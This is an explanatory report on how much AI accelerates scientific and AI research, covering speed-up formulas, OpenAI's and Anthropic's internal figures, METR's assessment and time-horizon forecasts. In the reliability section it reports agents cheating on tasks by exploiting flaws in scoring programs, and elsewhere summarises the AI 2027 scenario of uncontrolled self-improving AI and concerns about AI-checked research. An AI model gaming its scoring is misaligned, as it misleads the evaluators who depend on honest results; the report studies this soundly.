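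The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was more impressed by the amount of work in the paper, which he thinks would have taken years before AI. For now, the safest conclusion is probably that a physicist with Astra can develop an elaborate theory in months. Other physicists still have to work through it by hand, because no program can check a whole physical theory the way Lean checks a proof. The preprint has not been peer reviewed and should not yet count as an original contribution.

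### Do experiments set the pace?

Even a perfect theorist would have to wait for experiments. Suppose that thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time, and that AI makes the thinking *s* times faster. The thinking now takes *p*/*s* of the original time, and everything else still takes 1 − *p*. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If thinking takes up half of a project's time and AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the whole project runs only 1.98 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would raise that to 2. A tenfold speed-up from faster thinking alone would require thinking to take up at least 90% of the project's original time.

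Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 forecast commissioned by Google DeepMind, divides the sciences in much the same way. It expects desk research such as mathematics, software and early-stage molecular biology to flourish, and experimental work to advance proportionally less. Its forecast for desk research proved slightly too cautious, since it thought AI might solve the FrontierMath problems as early as 2027. Better models will find it harder to remove the limits on experiments. Epoch notes that any drug approved through clinical trials by 2030 is already in development, because trials and approval take so long.

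Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives the main opposing argument. He accepts that cells, animals and trials take time, but he thinks that a small number of discoveries drive much of the progress in biology and that better thinking could produce them much sooner. For example, he suspects that more talented researchers would have turned CRISPR into a tool sooner. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

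The formula does not rule this out, because it assumes that the experiments stay the same. If better choices cut experimental time by a factor of *m*, the speed-up becomes 1/((1 − *p*)/*m* + *p*/*s*). With *p* at 0.5, *s* at 100 and *m* at 5, it is about 9.5. Amodei's forecast therefore depends much more on whether AI can cut experimental time by four fifths than on how fast it thinks.

There is little sign of that yet. The models in Kanke's tests were poor at picking their own best experiment. CRISPR is also an easy example to choose in hindsight. A biologist in the 1990s could not have known which of the many oddities in bacterial DNA would matter, and finding out took experiments as well as thought.

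Laboratory automation could also raise *m*. Robots can work through the night and run many experiments at once, although they cannot make cells divide faster. Adam and Eve show that automation works in a narrow area. King thinks machines can already do the individual parts of science and that the remaining problem is to integrate them. Physics World reports that James Evans and colleagues want AI systems to gather new kinds of data as well as analyse existing data. This would matter most in fields that lack the data needed to decide between the leading hypotheses.

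### What scientists now delegate

OpenAI analysed more than 580,000 messages that 1,819 researchers sent to ChatGPT in 2026 through *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, a programme that offers free access to its leading models. UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas* reports that more than two thirds of the researchers used ChatGPT to generate or refine ideas, but over half of the average user's messages were about reading and writing. In January, Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) had reported that most scientists used ChatGPT for writing and communication, and the smallest share used it for analysis and calculation.

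OpenAI surveyed 251 scientists, who said ChatGPT helped them finish research tasks nearly twice as fast. They thought research programming would take almost three times as long without it. About 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting its answers. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, in which agents updated old research programs and much of the remaining work was also checking the results.

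If thinking takes half of a project and AI doubles its speed, the formula gives an overall gain of a third. Even that may be too high, since the estimates are the scientists' own. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) notes that the participants had chosen to apply for the programme and that nobody checked the automated system that sorted their messages. Epoch's more conservative baseline is a productivity gain of 10–20% on tasks outside the laboratory. It comes from trials with programmers who used much older tools, so it is probably too low for current models.

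### Contributions and faster fields

AI has already made original contributions to theoretical physics, if a new and correct answer to a specialist's question counts. The gluon and nine-loop results meet that standard, and someone other than the AI checked both. In biology, the best candidates are hypotheses such as Robin's, which have some laboratory support but no demonstrated benefit to patients.

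An AI system can speed up a whole field without working like a scientist, as AlphaFold shows. DeepMind's model predicts the shapes of proteins, and its public database covers more than 200 million of them. Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel prize for this work. AlphaFold gave biologists results that would otherwise have required slow experiments, but it never chose a question or proposed an explanation.

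Language models have yet to show a comparable effect. Woit reports that physicists are posting noticeably more preprints on high-energy theory each month, which he attributes to language models. But before the nine-loop calculation, he had heard of few significant new results from them. Even if AI speeds up individual researchers, their field may not advance faster if they all work on the same things. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024) found that research using AI covered a narrower range of topics and led to less follow-up work by other scientists. The study mostly covers older kinds of AI, but its early data on language models suggested the same pattern.

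AI's results in medicine will take longer to judge. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded to turn DeepMind's methods into drugs, has 17 candidate molecules in development. Even if AI designed them all perfectly, patients would still have to take them for long enough to show whether they work.

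## How far AI speeds up research inside AI companies

AI companies use their own models to develop the next ones, and AI may well automate this kind of research before any other. The experiments are digital, so an agent can run them without laboratory staff. Many take minutes or hours, and a program can often score the outcome, as it did for Chen and colleagues' agents. The companies also have unreleased models and a great deal of computing power to run them.

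A company can't try hundreds of versions of its largest experiments, because a full training run can occupy thousands of processors for weeks. Testing on small models isn't always a reliable substitute, since a method that improves a small model may not improve a large one. Scarce computing power therefore limits this part of AI research much as slow-growing cells limit biology.

The speed of research inside AI companies matters to other fields because these companies supply the models that mathematicians and biologists use. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems would develop better successors, which would then do the same. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that its systems can do this without people yet.

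### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set targets of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had met the first target by its own measurements. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated AI researcher would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend).

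According to the post, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agent use has kept rising. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave a figure of nearly six agent-workdays per researcher in a letter of 30 November, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

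These figures measure how long the agents run, not how much they achieve. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in eight hours.

OpenAI's figures on success are more informative. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, in sessions where this could be determined. Success rates generally rose from January to July for both short and long tasks. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This fits OpenAI's definition of a research intern, which allows for human direction, but it means the intern often needs help with tasks that a person could finish in a working day.

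OpenAI also sorted the agents' output, measured in tokens, by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the output. Planning would make up a small share of tokens even if agents did a lot of it, because a decision to drop a line of research takes a sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue is better evidence that agents do little of this planning.

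There are some signs of faster work at OpenAI. In August, researchers who ran experiments each ran more of them than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though it also had far more computing power by then. Several teams that held regular sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

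### Anthropic's index

Anthropic tracks the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning Claude does most of the work on a task while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to Inc. Russia, Claude played a substantial part in more than 90% of the research, but Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of new models.

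Anthropic assessed these figures itself and may have been too generous about what counts as leading. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend, so the rise since February is probably real, though its size is less certain.

AI's share of tasks can also overstate its contribution to progress, because companies will naturally hand over the easiest tasks first, and a project's success may depend on a few decisions that make up very little of the work. In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to choose.

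### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

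Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and documents about work that AI had done autonomously. METR interviewed about 15 employees. The interviews excluded especially sensitive topics, and METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR takes no payment for such work, but Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies give it free use of their models.

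METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR's staff disagreed about the figure, and METR would not be surprised if it were really 1.3 or 3. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, says the result seems to have gone against METR's expectations. METR had reasoned that a large acceleration was unlikely because improvements get harder to find and depend heavily on computing power.

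#### The benchmark figure

The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. This makes it possible to compare models released years apart, even when each benchmark is too hard for one or too easy for the other. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

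The measured acceleration is smaller when only public models are counted. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October.

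The estimate depends even more on the choice of method, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's analyses of the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from companies other than Anthropic. One possible reason is that Anthropic has found better ways to use AI in research than its competitors. Another is that Anthropic started from an unusually low rate and has been catching up, in which case some of its apparent acceleration has little to do with AI. METR lists an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

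It also lists as a limitation the index's focus on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did the engineering well but wrote papers that specialists rejected, so an index of well-specified tasks could rise quickly without much change in a model's ability to do open-ended research. But METR notes that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that the index had sometimes understated the models' growing effect on real work.

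#### How much of it is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to build a model) did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, tentatively about 80%, based on the interviews and a process of elimination. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

That 80% is a share of the increase, not of all progress. If Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, or 40% of the total. People, computing power and everything else would account for the other 60%.

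AI contributes mostly as an assistant. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI assistance was speeding up their research more than fully autonomous AI work was, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In his summary, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. By that account, Anthropic does not have an AI that makes original contributions to AI research at the highest level, though AI may have nearly doubled the speed of the people who do.

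#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and would have given competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say which ones relied on removed evidence. METR admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

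Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR also warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. A finding of rapid progress might well have attracted investors, but it could also have brought stricter regulation, so it is hard to say which finding would have suited the company. McCandlish promised a separate report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

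Other documents from the autumn mostly support the same conclusion. In September, METR (2026) spent ten business days testing Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, to judge whether the model would "dramatically" accelerate Anthropic's research or whether AI had already done so. One of its five tests was a version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the November assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. These sources are not independent, since they rely on the same company's models and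 much of the same data.

### Why 12 times the productivity is not 12 times the progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR estimates a multiplier of about 2 for the company as a whole.

Both numbers could be right, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for training runs to finish and for colleagues to agree on what to try next. By the previous section's formula for experimental science, a 12-fold gain for individuals would double overall progress if the work that AI speeds up used to take up about 55% of a project's time.

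The figure of 12 is also probably too high. Employees gave their answers quickly, and METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People may think of the tasks where the model helped most. They may also count work they would not have done without it, such as an extra chart or a fifth version of an experiment. If a tool lets someone do 12 hours of work in one hour, but the result is worth only two hours of their time, the real gain is closer to a factor of 2.

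People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools date from early 2025, so the result is no guide to what AI can do now, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample, the company's framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

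#### Inferring research from code

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the speedup from code output rather than from researchers' own reports of their productivity. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) acknowledged that this did not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He then applied several standard economic models, each of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

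A simple model shows how such a calculation can work. Suppose research output is proportional to

*C*^*a* × *W*^(1 − *a*)

where *C* is the amount of code, *W* is the amount of other work and *a* is the importance of code. If code rises eightfold, other work stays the same and *a* is 0.4, output rises by a factor of 8^0.4, or about 2.3. With *a* at 0.2, it rises by only about 1.5.

Kwa's conclusion depends on each line of the new code being as useful as a line of the old. That is doubtful, because language models can be wordy and code that takes almost no effort to write may not be worth much. He presents the estimate as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. The estimate also concerns the output of individual researchers, so even if he is right, Anthropic as a whole could have sped up by less.

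### Does the speed-up feed itself?

A company that works twice as fast will reach its next model sooner. If that model speeds up research again, progress could keep accelerating. The main argument against this is that each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so the extra speed may only keep progress steady.

Suppose each generation of models makes research *a* times as fast as the one before, but the next improvement of the same size takes *b* times as much work. Each generation then takes *b*/*a* times as long to develop as the last. If the first takes six months, *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 1.3, the next three take 5.2, 4.5 and 3.9 months. If *a* is only 1.2, the next two take 6.5 and 7 months, so progress slows even though AI helps more with every generation.

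The first case can't hold literally, because it would fit an infinite number of generations into 45 months. At some point *a* would probably fall. If AI already does 55% of the work 12 times faster, doing that same work 120 times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 2 to 2.2. To keep *a* high, AI has to take over work that it currently leaves to people, such as deciding which experiments should get a large share of the computing power, or find ways to learn as much from fewer experiments. In the controlled tests, agents were weak at this kind of judgement.

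METR found no strong evidence that *b* is large enough to stop the process. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress within 12 months, and it thinks there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as Anthropic provided more detail, and it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't examine it. Some forecasters moved their dates earlier after reading the report.

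The doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress may have been a one-time increase, perhaps because coding agents became good enough for daily use in late 2025, or it may be the start of a continuing rise. A year of data is too short to tell which, given that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If the rise is continuing, the rate should clearly increase again during 2027, by more than growth in computing power could explain.

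In a letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November, the AI Security Institute wrote that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). According to Inc. Russia, the institute thinks progress could speed up substantially in 2027 but doesn't know when or by how much. The institute says shortages of computing power and new training data could slow progress, as could the models' inability to interpret ambiguous results by themselves. The letter draws on data from OpenAI and Anthropic, so its assessment is not fully independent of the companies' own figures.

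The institute also raises a problem that appears long before full automation. If agents produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking, and mistakes those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models. This is mainly a safety concern, but it could also slow research, because a team that builds on a false result may lose more time than the agent saved.

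Better measurements would help, though they are becoming harder to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update of 20 November, reached that conclusion about publicly available models. OpenAI has since proposed tracking the perplexity of its base models, which doesn't depend on staff opinions or on tasks with a right answer, and has published the trend over time, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, thezvi). A base model has had only the first stage of training, and perplexity measures how poorly it predicts text, so lower is better. A sudden, sustained improvement in the trend would be good evidence that pre-training research had sped up. The measure would still miss gains from reinforcement learning, and it can't show whether a model has become any better at choosing what to study.

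## Extrapolating the trends

In early 2023, the leading language model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person three or four minutes. By late 2026, the leading models succeeded as often on tasks that take about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information on METR's latest tests. If that growth continues, AI will soon complete tasks as long as a research project. Some of the best-known forecasts of AI researchers started from this trend.

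### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and chose human time because it predicts a model's success well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that this is because agents usually have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

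METR first hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience and times them on tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the example of speeding up a Python program by using a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. METR then averages the times of the successful attempts at each task.

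Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve is logistic, which means it falls in an S-shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

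METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses two possible misreadings of the term "time horizon". A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

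### How fast the horizon is growing

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The last figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 170 to 729 minutes. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had affected its measurements. In May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

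The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. The time horizon doubled every 196 days (about seven months) measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3, and an 89-day one by 17. According to Faisal, the November update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but the November figure shows no sign of that yet.

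The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new tasks.

### From a working day to a doctorate

The projected time to reach a target horizon is the number of doublings needed, log₂(target/current), multiplied by the doubling time. From the 16-hour horizon of spring 2026, a working month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away. That takes about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 24 if it doubles every seven. A four-year doctorate, at about 8,000 hours, is nine doublings away, which takes 36 months at the faster rate and 63 at the slower one.

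A system that fails half the time may not be good enough. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, at four hours. From there, a working month is 5.4 doublings away, which would take 22 or 38 months depending on the doubling time. Starting from 3.1 hours, it would take 5.8 doublings, or 23 or 40 months. The table uses Naam's four hours.

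| Target | Success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 50% | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Working month | 80% | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Doctorate | 50% | Spring 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Doctorate | 80% | End of 2029 | Autumn 2032 |

The dates span more than five years, even though they all come from the same model's results. At the faster rate, changing only the target and success rate moves the date by two and a half years.

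The faster rate has fitted the evidence better so far. It implied a horizon of about 38 hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, while the slower rate implied about 26. METR's estimate for Astra is about 40 hours, or a working week. The match is partly luck, because both projections started from 16 hours, which was only the limit of what METR could measure in the spring, and METR has since changed the tasks. If the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September 2026, it will reach a working month in spring 2027 and 8,000 hours around the end of 2028.

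A lower success rate is enough for some kinds of work. Mythos Preview's horizons of 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80% fit the formula with *β* equal to 1, which gives the model about a 9% chance of completing a month-long task. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 60% of the time. GPT-5's results show that attempts aren't fully independent, but cheap repeated attempts are still very useful when a program can pick out the one that worked, as Lean can with proofs.

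The 8,000-hour figure is also debatable. METR times people who already have the skills for a task, whereas doctoral students spend much of their four years acquiring them. If an experienced researcher could produce the same thesis in 2,000 hours, the target would be two doublings closer, which would bring the date forward by eight or 14 months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index offers another way to measure the trend, without relying on METR's tasks alone. It works much like the statistics behind standardised examinations. Each model has an ability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which reflects how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

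1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch finds the values that best fit all the scores together. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take. The units are arbitrary, so a ten-point rise has no meaning until someone connects it to something else.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five-point gain on the index. According to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch puts progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, those rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. This supports the faster trend, but not independently, because the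 rule comes from METR's results.

A high score on the index does not guarantee that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the index.

### AI 2027 and its successors

The most influential forecast based on time horizons is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In it, recursive self-improvement leads by the end of 2027 to a superintelligence that humans do not control. Kokotajlo and his co-writers, most of whom work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, have said that the scenario was faster than their median forecast.

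In the scenario, AI's time horizon grows faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. The argument is that a person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so later doublings may require less additional skill. If AI acquires the same general ability to keep a project on track, its horizon could increase rapidly, and the dates in the table would be too late.

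Early results seemed to count against the scenario. In August 2025, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year. One commenter did not see how any model could improve on GPT-5 eightfold in that time. No model seems to have done so by December, but according to Naam's figure, Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only months behind the curve.

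#### The August forecast

The AI Futures Project once called METR's time-horizon measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. By August 2026 it was less enthusiastic. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially, which greatly affects the forecast.

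They preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI had doubled programmers' speed, a gain of 1 over normal speed, and he thought this gain was doubling every five months. He estimated that an "automated coder" would require an uplift of 20. At that point, a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Going from a gain of 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or 4.2, doublings, which gives May 2028.

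After weighing other evidence, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. All three assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could, and judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

#### The November forecast

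Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds within three months because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. On 10 November, their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. This threshold is higher than the one for the automated coder, because the AI also has to choose what to investigate. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

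From METR's estimates of a doubled pace and an 80% share for AI, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had multiplied Anthropic's pace by 1.7, which is about 2^0.8. They calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | What it extends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at judging what is worth pursuing, at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
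| Labour speed-up | Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per index point | The growing effect of each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered model | Simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

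The filtered model is the most elaborate method. It starts with the team's existing model, which simulates many possible futures under different assumptions, such as how quickly research taste improves. The team kept only the futures in which AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7 in November 2026, then checked when a superhuman AI researcher arrived in them. The model allows for AI speeding up its own development, which most of the simpler methods leave out. The dates were later when the team also required the futures to match an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026, because this implied slower growth in many of them.

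Most of the methods point to 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they all rely heavily on Anthropic's staff and data. If the true AI-driven speed-up is much smaller than 1.7, as METR's wide range allows, several of the estimates will be wrong in the same direction. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

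Filtering assumes that the measured speed-up is accurate and that the model is still reliable in its most extreme futures. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, so the measurement may be too high or the model may be wrong. In the typical future that remains after filtering, AI in September 2026 already had the research taste of a median researcher, which is hard to reconcile with how poorly models picked their own best experiments in Kanke's tests.

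Lifland and colleagues accept that their earlier model was wrong. They suggest several possible reasons, including one about the period just before AI fully automates coding, but they call this analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. They also infer that each additional point on Epoch's index has recently sped up research more than the one before. If so, AI's usefulness could be rising sharply even while benchmark scores rise steadily.

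Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### How reliable are the measurements?

METR's January set had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. The November update added much longer tasks, whose times are also estimates. Estimates are hard to avoid, since timing several people on a month-long task would be slow and expensive.

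Errors in the human times have little effect on the trend's doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertain times and failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A plausible systematic error in the human times could, however, raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, that would move the projected dates by about five months.

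The measured doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. Their fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, so METR would underestimate recent models' horizons, and the true trend would be faster than the measured one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

Cheating is another source of uncertainty, because an agent can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find such runs, and changes the scores where necessary. There are so few long tasks that a handful of these scoring decisions could noticeably change a leading model's horizon. Treating every cheating run as a failure may also understate what a model can do, because it might have completed the task honestly if cheating had been impossible.

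### Do the results carry over to real work?

Naam's main objection is that AI does far worse on real work than on METR's tasks. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. An estimate based on METR's tasks and the Epoch index would be 41 times too long for Google and 33 times for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

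Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times professionals who, like new contractors, know little about a project when they start. Someone who already works on the project might be up to ten times faster, so a 40-hour task on METR's scale could take them a few hours.

OpenAI's own figures support Naam on the size of the gap but are more mixed on growth. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. In October, the success rate was therefore 11 percentage points lower on tasks twice as long. If it changed by the same amount with each halving of task length, it would reach 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about 20 minutes, which is close to Naam's figure.

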